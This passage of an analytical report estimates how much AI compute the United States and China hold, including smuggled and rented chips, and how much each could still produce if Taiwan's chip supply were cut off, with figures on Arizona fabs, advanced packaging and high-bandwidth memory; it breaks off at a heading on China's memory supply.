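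The answer also depends on how long the cut-off lasts and which year is being considered. The LessWrong post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another source's forecast that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. If the first is right, the United States could have new supply before China had closed much of the gap. After a 15-year slump, most of today's chips would be worn out, and the country that had built more working factories would have more compute.

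## How much compute each side already holds

Neither government publishes a count of the AI chips in its country, and nearly every estimate in circulation goes back to Epoch AI.

The best recent figure for the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post based on Epoch AI's data. The post attributes around 16 million of them to American cloud companies. In January, Epoch AI had put the world total at more than 15 million. The difference could be explained by an extra quarter of sales. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would turn 15 million into 20 million in three months. So 20 million is probably the total for the end of 2025.

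Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million on that date, not counting smuggled chips. By that count, American companies would lead by about fourteen to one, twice the seven-to-one lead inferred from customs records.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who owns its chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing Nvidia's revenue by the average price of each chip. It then multiplies that number by the chip's rated performance.

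To work out who bought them, it combines Nvidia's own statements with analysts' estimates. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue at 19%, which is about 21% of the data-centre part. The largest buyers also pay 5–10% less than others, so their money goes further. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

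(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to about 1.06, and Microsoft's 21% of the revenue becomes about 22% of the chips.

Electricity capacity provides a check on estimates of compute. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. From this and the mix of chips on sale at the time, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents running. If CoreWeave got as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it would have had 734,000, only 6% less.

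The American total also matches company ownership figures reasonably well. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI brings the share to about 78% of the world total, an amount close to the 16 million in the May post.

The Chinese total is less certain. Epoch AI starts with the chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, and adds 10–20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the controls began. This gives about 400,000 H100-equivalents of legally bought Nvidia compute. Most of the remaining 760,000 or so must be Huawei's, since Epoch AI assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, at least by rated performance. Epoch AI's *AI chip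 sales* covers only five chip designers. Huawei is the only Chinese one, so the total leaves out chips from its smaller Chinese rivals and is somewhat too low.

The customs estimate instead combines trade records from around the world with domestic production data to work out which country the chips ended up in, regardless of who owns them.

### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 11%

The lowest published figure for China's share of world AI compute, just over 5%, covers what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips. (Dividing 1.16 million by 20 million gives nearly 6%, so the world total was probably a little above 20 million.)

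The customs figure of about 10% counts chips in China, and smuggling probably explains most of the difference. Chinese customs may record smuggled servers that don't appear in Nvidia's Chinese revenue. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.16 million raises China's share to about 9%.

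The 11% figure measures power rather than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its power figures on the most electricity each chip is designed to draw for long periods. Chinese-owned chips need more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Abilene gets about 860. If all Chinese-owned chips were as efficient as Horinger's and all others as efficient as Abilene's, the Chinese companies' 5–6% of the compute would draw about 10% of the power, so the 5% and 11% figures could describe the same chips.

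Counts of large data centres are better evidence for the American share than for the Chinese one. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025, close to the 72% in the customs data. But a Federal Reserve note (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in such data cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

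### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in diverted or missing chips. The bottom of the range is hard to believe, because it would mean that investigators and journalists had found almost all the smuggled chips.

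Earlier evidence was much thinner. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. The $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade data suggests a similar number, since it would buy 80,000 to 107,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Malaysia is only one route.

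*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December 2026 article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Using Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, that would be about 1 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s and 1.8 million if they were all newer B200s. The total may include a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's range doesn't cover, and the conversion would be too high if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. Still, this is the most recent evidence, and it makes the lower half of Epoch AI's range look less likely.

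The table shows how much the smuggling estimate changes the American lead at the end of 2025. It uses a world total of 20 million, with 16 million owned by American companies and 14.4 million (72% of the total) located in the United States.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | China's share of the world | US lead, by chips US companies own | US lead, by chips in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
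| None | 1.16 million | 6% | 14 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 1.45 million | 7% | 11 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.82 million | 9% | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.76 million | 14% | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

At the median, the US has nine times as much compute as China, the same ratio that *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses. If smuggling is at the top of its range rather than the bottom, the US lead is roughly half as large.

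The effect on when China would overtake the United States is much smaller, because that date depends on the difference between the two countries' stocks. Using the high estimate instead of the low one reduces the difference from about 14.6 million H100-equivalents to 13.2 million, or 9%. If China started at 880,000 H100-equivalents a year and doubled its output every year, while the United States made none, China would overtake it less than two months sooner. Smuggled chips would matter more in the first year or two, when they could nearly double China's available compute.

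China may have more compute than any of these totals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the stock from how much AI work Chinese companies do, assuming that only 10–30% of the country's chips are working at a given moment. Changing this share by one percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents. If the method simply divides the work by the share, the central estimate of 20% implies a stock of about 3.7 million, and the full range implies 2.5 million to over 7 million. But Epoch AI's 1.82 million could do the same amount of work if about 40% of the chips were busy, which isn't an absurd rate. Because so little is known about Chinese utilisation, the analysis is not strong evidence of a large hidden stock.

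All these figures are about a year old, and the American lead has probably grown since. If 72% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia should make in 2026 go to the United States, the American stock will reach about 31 million by the end of the year. Adding Huawei's 880,000 to the median Chinese total gives 2.7 million, so the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China. This rough projection omits Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips on the American side, and this year's smuggling, any licensed Nvidia sales and the smaller Chinese designers on the Chinese side.

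### Chips abroad and chips for rent

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents AI compute from Oracle. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's, and customs data would assign them to the country where the data centre stands. ByteDance can use them much as if it owned them in peacetime, but it could lose access within hours in a war.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. The May post puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound seems to be roughly the American clouds' 16 million minus what American AI developers rent, which would leave almost nothing for other customers. The lower bound is more useful. Even 670,000 would match the median estimate for smuggling and raise China's available compute to about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a newer dataset that tracks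 who uses compute, but the dataset covers only five leading AI developers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that Chinese companies can legally rent chips from clouds in the United States and in third countries. Rented chips are good enough for training the most advanced models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial work. Autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips. Losing cloud access might therefore hurt a Chinese AI company more than the Chinese army.

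China's access to Nvidia chips had already become harder by November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had begun requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes American policy as caught between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing its controls.

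In a war, the US government could close Chinese accounts at American clouds more easily than at clouds owned by companies in Malaysia or Singapore, although those companies would also depend on American suppliers for future chips. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, so these companies have few of their own chips abroad to lose.

American companies also own AI compute abroad. They own about 80% of the world's AI compute, while about 72% is in the United States. The difference is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies officially own in total. This is rough because the two percentages come from different methods, and some chips in the United States have foreign owners. American customers could keep using their overseas data centres over the network unless a host government seized them or the fighting cut their power or cables. If the United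 States lost all of them, its lead over China at the median smuggling estimate would fall from about 9:1 to 8:1. China would gain the chips only if it controlled the places where they were.

Other countries hold compute that belongs to neither side. Government-backed projects outside the United States accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries are American allies and might lend the United States computing time, though it can't count on that.

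A government also may not be free to use all of its country's chips as it wants. Meta and Google use many of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute and the United States could not. That would make the American lead less useful for any single national project, but a government at war would have strong reasons to take computing time away from advertising.

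### Chips in warehouses

A stockpile of finished chips would soften the effect of a cut-off, and Nvidia has the only large one on public record. At the end of 2025, its inventory was worth $21 billion, or about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, which is roughly four weeks of sales. Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its ownership estimates. If Nvidia kept the same ratio of inventory to sales at its 2026 pace, the inventory would correspond to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

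The $21 billion inventory figure is hard to convert into a number of usable chips. Companies record inventory at cost, so $21 billion of finished chips would sell for much more. But the total also includes parts and half-finished products, some of which are presumably in Taiwan.

Data-centre companies also hold some chips that are not yet running. CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was running 781,000, so about 8% were waiting for power or installation. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a five-week delay between sale and operation leaves about 8% of all chips ever sold not yet running, and a three-month delay leaves 20%. Much of the compute already sold on the day of a cut-off would therefore start running over the following months, though servers still at an assembly plant in Taiwan might never arrive.

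China's known stockpile consists mainly of Huawei's foreign-made parts. There seem to be no public figures for finished AI chips in Chinese warehouses, but if utilisation is as low as ChinaTalk assumes, plenty of installed chips are idle. Neither government is publicly known to keep a reserve of AI chips comparable to the oil reserves many countries hold. Such a reserve could be secret, but it would be expensive because the chips would lose much of their value within a few years.

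### How long chips last

Epoch AI's estimate that an AI chip lasts three to six years is mostly a judgement about when owners replace chips. The think tank IFP found that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. A chip that is no longer good enough to train the newest models can still do easier work for years.

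There is little hard evidence on when owners retire chips. In its model of CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumed, without records of chips leaving service, that the company retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023 but would retire none in 2026 because customers still wanted old ones. These assumptions suggest that demand affects retirement at least as much as physical wear does. During a cut-off, nobody could buy replacements, so owners would keep running chips they would otherwise have scrapped.

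Nobody can yet know how many H100s will still work after eight or ten years, because the oldest are only about four years old. Epoch AI counts chips sold rather than chips still working, so its totals would overstate the stock by more each year after deliveries stopped.

### What a rating leaves out

Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, shows how uncertain a figure in H100-equivalents can be. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible on its roofs in satellite images. The type and size of the units show how much heat they can remove, and so roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings have dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested three of them were already running.

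Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, allowing four months between sale and installation. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The campus comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with each 910C rated at about 0.76. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of four, even though this is a single site that satellites can photograph.

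The largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is far bigger than Horinger. Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had 7% as much compute, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since raised its figure for the American site to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers that to about 5.5%. Colossus 2 alone now has more rated compute than Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China's chips are spread over many smaller sites, which makes it harder to use a large share of them to train one model.

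Electricity is the easiest of Horinger's disadvantages for China to overcome. The campus uses about 1.8 times as much power as Abilene for the same rated compute, but China has plenty of power and can build more data centres. Horinger's next building will not improve this ratio. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fifth AI building will bring the site to 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That building should use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, which has a lower 8-bit rating than the 910C. The lower figure may reflect the limits of the rating as much as those of the chip, because the rating ignores memory.

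Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering users. To produce each small piece of text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read them 30 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users at once produces more text from each read, but slow memory still leaves processors idle. Ratings based on arithmetic speed can therefore understate some of China's stock. Nvidia slowed the H20's arithmetic to comply with American rules but gave it fast memory, so it runs models better than its rating suggests.

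Training a large model depends more on networking, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Weaker chips make this harder because more of them have to be connected, and it takes more than three Huawei 910Cs to match the rating of one Nvidia B200. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei plans to connect far more chips into each high-speed system and to improve its software, which determines how much of the hardware's capacity developers can use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips have tended to have many defects and are split among different AI developers.

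Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much weak software and slow networks reduce Huawei's usable compute, but their effect on the national totals can't yet be very large. At the median smuggling estimate, well over half of China's rated compute at the end of 2025 came from Nvidia. If Huawei's chips did only half as much useful work as Nvidia chips with the same rating, China's total would fall from 1.82 million to about 1.44 million, and the American lead would grow from nine to one to eleven to one. Uncertainty about smuggling changes the ratio by more than that. After a cut-off, though, nearly all of China's new chips would be Chinese, so weak software or slow networks would hold back more of its stock each year.

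## What the United States could still make without Taiwan

*Taiwan semiconductor supply chain* (Emberland, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI. After a cut-off, American companies would have to rely on factories at home and in allied countries such as South Korea and Japan. Those factories could make a lot of processor dies but turn far fewer of them into finished AI chips, because most of the world's advanced packaging is in Taiwan.

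### Processor dies from Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, already makes dies for leading AI chips. It has been in volume production since late 2024, using N4, a 4-nanometre-class process. Its yield, the share of dies that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Nvidia began volume production of Blackwell wafers there in October 2025, according to Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable*.

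The factory's output is uncertain. TSMC says only that the Arizona site will make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Silicon Wire puts the first factory's initial capacity at about 10,000 a month, growing towards 30,000. A poster on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki guessed 20,000 or more.

Apple's orders provide a rough check on estimates of the Arizona factory's output. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) describes Apple as the site's first and largest customer, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the factory is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If those chips average 60 to 100 square millimetres and nine in ten work, Apple alone needs about 8,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. The factory also makes wafers for Nvidia, so 10,000 a month looks too low for its total output and 20,000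 is a reasonable guess.

About 60 dies the size of Blackwell's fit on a wafer. Suppose 45 of them work. Each Blackwell uses two dies and is worth about 2.4 H100-equivalents, so a line running 1,000 wafers a month could supply dies for

1,000 × 12 × 45 ÷ 2 × 2.4 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents a year.

At 20,000 wafers a month, that would come to 13 million a year if the factory made only Blackwells and they could all be packaged. AI chips need relatively few wafers. The 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 would take only about 22,000 wafers a month if every chip had two dies. The research firm TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre output alone should reach about 180,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

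TSMC is adding more factories in Arizona, but slowly. It is installing machines in the second and expects to start 3-nanometre production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. The third will make 2-nanometre chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that machines will start to arrive there in September 2027, but TSMC's target for volume production is only "by the end of the decade". In July 2026, TSMC was still preparing the site for the fourth. It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December and gave no production date.

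The long-term plan is much larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 chip and packaging plants, costing a total of $265 billion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports a goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month but gives no date for reaching it. If the cut-off came in 2027, the United States would have one of these plants working and a second nearly ready.

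### Intel and Samsung

Intel's newest process, 18A, runs at Fab 52, also in Arizona. The factory could make few AI dies, if any, in the first year or two of a cut-off, because Intel uses 18A for its own PC and server processors and Nvidia's current AI chips are designed only for TSMC's processes. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts Fab 52's likely maximum at about 40,000 wafers a month, though this is a rough estimate. If all those wafers went to AI chips, the same arithmetic as for TSMC would give 26 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Nvidia's entire expected output in 2026.

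Samsung doesn't make the dies for the leading AI chips either. It has advanced lines in South Korea, which a wider war could disrupt, and a newer site in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 Elon Musk announced that the Texas factory would make Tesla's AI6 chip. A company that already has a chip designed for Samsung's process would have a big advantage in a cut-off, since it could simply order more.

Newcomers may also add capacity. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing a partnership with Terafab, Musk's chip factory project, and assessing sites in Texas. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said TSMC would have to operate any shared factory. Terafab would then depend on the same engineers as TSMC's Arizona factories.

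### Packaging is the bottleneck

In January 2026, wafers made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Stratechery noted. TSMC has since signed contracts and started construction, but there is little sign that it has opened any new packaging lines in the United States.

In June TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) describes it as a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor. When Amkor broke ground on its Arizona plant in October 2025, it planned to start production in early 2028. GeekRadar reports that TSMC also began early work on its own first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, but TSMC hasn't announced which chips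 the plant will handle or when.

TSMC should be able to process about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). These are packaging wafers, which carry interposers rather than processors. If TSMC has about 90% of the market, as Akimitsu estimates, the 2026 figure implies that all other companies together can process about 14,000 a month.

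Even that remainder is partly Taiwanese. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AMD's Helios AI system relies on two packaging companies based in Taiwan, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision. UMC, which AsiaAI.FYI names as another alternative, is also Taiwanese, though it has factories abroad. If half of the remainder is outside Taiwan, the United States and its allies could package about 7,000 wafers a month, though the true figure could easily be lower.

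An interposer is much larger than a die, so Nvidia might get only ten working Blackwells from each packaging wafer. (At that rate, its 5.9 million chips would need about 49,000 packaging wafers a month, which would leave a plausible share of TSMC's capacity for Google, AMD and others.) A line running 1,000 packaging wafers a month would then produce about 290,000 H100-equivalents a year. Packaging everything that Arizona's first factory could make would take 45,000 wafers a month, and 7,000 would handle less than a sixth of it.

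Intel is probably the best source of extra packaging capacity. Its packaging method joins dies with small bridges of silicon instead of a full interposer, and it has run an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico since 2024. TSMC's shortage has already led AI chip designers to consider Intel for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI. Nvidia would have to redesign the package and perhaps the connections on the die, but that is a smaller job than moving the processor to another foundry.

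The largest chips would be the hardest to keep making. TSMC is mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest single die, and Wei said in October that he thought no other company could do so. American designers might have to return to smaller packages, such as Blackwell's.

The United States could also make AI chips that don't need advanced packaging. Some of Nvidia's workstation and server cards use ordinary graphics memory, which sits on the circuit board beside the processor, so they need neither HBM nor an interposer. The RTX PRO 6000, which has one large Blackwell-generation die, is rated at about half an H100-equivalent. That is less than half as much per unit of silicon area as a Blackwell with HBM, and the slower memory would put it further behind at running large models. But Amkor and others can do the simpler packaging outside Taiwan, and 10,000 wafers of these dies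 a month would provide about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a year.

### Memory and servers

HBM would probably not be scarce, at least at first, because a collapse in packaging would also cut demand for it. If American companies could package 480,000 Blackwells in a year, with eight stacks of HBM each, they would need about 3.8 million stacks. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need 47 million at the same eight per chip. SK Hynix and Samsung could supply 3.8 million stacks many times over unless the war reached South Korea.

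Memory production still depends partly on Taiwan. Micron, the American supplier, makes much of its memory there. Each stack of HBM also sits on a base die that manages its connections, and TrendForce (2026) lists HBM base dies among the products of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Older HBM, including the kind in Blackwell, uses base dies that the memory companies make themselves. This is another reason the United States would probably fall back on Blackwell rather than continue with its newest designs.

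Servers would cause more trouble in the first months. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has 150 partners in Taiwan, and AMD's Helios also relies on Taiwanese companies, including Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. These companies put chips on boards and boards into racks, which also contain power supplies, cooling plates, cables and connectors. A rack can't run if an essential part is missing, even a cheap one.

This work is still much easier to move than chipmaking, because it needs fewer specialised machines and Taiwanese companies already do some of it in North America. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build its AI systems in Houston and Fort Worth. The volumes would also be small. At 72 chips per rack, 480,000 Blackwells would fill about 6,700 racks, compared with 82,000 for all the chips Nvidia expects to make in 2026. Shortages of parts could delay the first year's servers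 by several months, but they probably wouldn't limit output for long after that.

### Why production can't move quickly

Engineers design a chip for one manufacturing process. The layout follows the manufacturer's rules on how thin wires can be and how close together transistors can sit. It also includes ready-made blocks, for memory and for connections to other chips, that work only on that process. To move Blackwell to Intel's 18A, Nvidia would have to replace those blocks, redo and check the layout, order new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and run test wafers. Each test takes months, and a serious error means another test. Thompson's estimate that this takes years seems right for a large AI chip, though a government in a hurry might speed up the work.

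Moving a design between two TSMC factories that run the same process avoids most of this work. AMD, for example, has tested its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Arizona and plans to make the sixth generation there on TSMC's 2-nanometre process (AMD, 2026).

New factories also take a long time to build and qualify. Builders have to finish the structure and its supplies of clean air, water and chemicals before the machines can go in. Qualifying the production lines can then take up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. An error at any one of the thousand or more manufacturing steps can ruin a wafer. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* in July 2026, Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to full production.

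TSMC's Arizona factories also depend on people in Taiwan. TSMC develops its processes there, and its most experienced engineers help overseas factories when something goes wrong. Without their help, the Arizona factories could probably keep running their existing processes for a while, but a sudden fall in yield or a broken machine would be harder to fix. TSMC plans to build a research centre in Arizona and a water plant that should recycle at least 90% of the site's water from 2028. These would make the site more self-sufficient but would not help much in 2027.

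However, a cut-off would free a lot of equipment. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. If those 13 could no longer be finished, equipment makers could send the machines meant for them to Arizona, Texas, Japan or South Korea. TSMC describes equipment supply as tight, so this would help. Buildings and trained staff would then be the main limits.

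### How long recovery might take

The LessWrong post cites two recovery estimates, 20 months and 15 years, which measure different things. A company could catch up with TSMC's technology in 20 months and still make only a fraction as many chips. The 15-year forecast dates from 2022, before TSMC began volume production in Arizona, and is based on the assumption that the world would need decades to recover the know-how behind Taiwan's factories and machines.

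Neither estimate is specific to AI chips, and the record of actual factories is a better guide.

| What exists when the cut-off comes | Likely time to volume production | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A working line that switches to a chip already proven on it | About six months | Wafers take several months to process |
| A new factory with its machines installed | Up to a year, sometimes longer | EMSNow |
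| A finished building without machines | About two years | TSMC's second Arizona factory |
| A site with no building | Three to four years or more | TSMC's first Arizona factory, announced in 2020 |
| No process and no factory | Five to seven years | TSMC |

These times come from peacetime, when engineers could fly in from Taiwan and spare parts arrived on schedule. Losing that support would slow construction, but governments could speed it up in an emergency by waiving permits and paying for round-the-clock work. It is hard to know which effect would be larger. The times are probably shorter for packaging plants, since TSMC expects to double its packaging capacity in about two years.

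### What phone and PC chips could add

The fastest way to get more AI dies would be to switch Apple's production at TSMC's Arizona factory to AI dies. Apple's 8,000 to 15,000 wafers a month there could supply dies for about 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents a year. TSMC already makes Nvidia's Blackwell dies in the same factory, so it wouldn't need a new process, and the US government could use the Defense Production Act to put AI orders first. Apple would lose chips for phones, tablets and watches when it had probably already lost most of its supply from Taiwan.

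Diverting wafers from Apple's phone chips to AI chips would achieve little in the first year, because packaging would already limit output and the lines that package phone chips can't do CoWoS packaging. Even 7,000 packaging wafers a month would use only about 3,100 processor wafers, which Arizona could probably supply without taking any from Apple. Early on, diverted wafers would mainly be used for AI chips with ordinary memory. Diversion would become much more valuable after two or three years, once new packaging plants had opened.

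PC capacity is less useful than it appears. Intel's lines could switch to AI chips only after Nvidia or another designer had a chip design ready for them. Data centres also need ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and Wei said in July that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors. If the government switched every server-processor line to AI chips, there could be no servers to put those chips in.

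### Low, middle and high estimates

The table gives the AI compute that American buyers could add in the first, third and fifth years after a cut-off at the start of 2027. The figures are rough because nobody publishes a reliable count of advanced packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

| | First year | Third year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low:** packaging wafers a month | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
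| H100-equivalents a year | 0.3 million | 1.4 million | 4.3 million |
| **Middle:** packaging wafers a month | 4,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| H100-equivalents a year | 1.6 million | 5.8 million | 14 million |
| **High:** packaging wafers a month | 7,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| H100-equivalents a year | 3.4 million | 13 million | 29 million |

All three cases assume that TSMC's first Arizona factory keeps running, that South Korea keeps supplying memory, and that American buyers get everything the allied factories make. They also assume chips get no better than Blackwell. In the low case, the new packaging plants open late and are hard to staff. In the middle case, the United States and its allies expand their monthly packaging capacity by about 8,000 wafers each year at first, and later by 15,000. The high case requires adding 19,000 a year, rising to about 28,000. That would be very fast, but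 TSMC plans to add about 65,000 a year in peacetime.

The first-year figures also include some chips with ordinary memory, which need no advanced packaging. TSMC would make them in the second half of the year, using 3,000 wafers a month in the middle case and 10,000 in the high case. These chips add about 0.4 million H100-equivalents in the middle case and 1.4 million in the high case. In the third-year figures, these wafers are assumed to go into better chips instead.

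The supply of processor dies doesn't limit any of the totals if Arizona expands roughly as planned. The middle case needs about 22,000 processor wafers a month in the fifth year, which is slightly more than the first factory probably makes now. The high case needs about 44,000, which would take two Arizona factories, or one plus production from Intel or Samsung.

American supply would be very low in the first year. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the middle estimate for a whole year of American supply. In the middle case, annual supply would stay below Nvidia's 2026 level for at least five years.

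Better chips would raise these numbers. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 averages about 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, because it includes newer designs than Blackwell. If the United States could make and package chips that good, the flow of compute from chips with HBM would be about 60% higher in every case. Arizona's second factory will have the process generation needed for some of these chips from late 2027, but their packages may be too large for anyone outside Taiwan to make at first.

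Production could fall below the low estimate. If TSMC's first Arizona factory stopped for lack of parts or engineers, the United States would have almost no new AI chips until TSMC's staff there restarted it or someone finished designing a chip for Intel or Samsung to make, and that could take two years or more.

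## What China could still make without Taiwan

If Taiwan's chip supply were cut off, Chinese factories would keep most of their AI chip production, but that production is small. While the United States would be short of packaging, China would be short of high-bandwidth memory, because it can make far more processor dies than it can pair with memory.

### How domestic the "domestic" chips have been

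Until recently, Huawei's chips depended heavily on TSMC and Samsung. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC while SMIC was still struggling to get production going. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which use one die each, and most of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which use two. Those shipments needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. If every die had come from TSMC, Huawei would have had around 400,000 TSMC dies left at the start of 2026. SMIC made some of them, so Huawei probably had more left. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026, so Huawei would have few or none left if Taiwan's supply were cut off in 2027.

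The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mainly from Samsung, which supplied 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million stacks shipped to China. Samsung shipped 7 million of its stacks between 2 December 2024, when the US government announced controls on HBM, and the end of that month, when it required full compliance.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 7.6 million, including those in failed packages. That left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in during 2025 had saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which raises the total to 430,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use all of this memory in 2026. Other Chinese designers got the other 2.6 million stacks, and it is unclear how many they still have.

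### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

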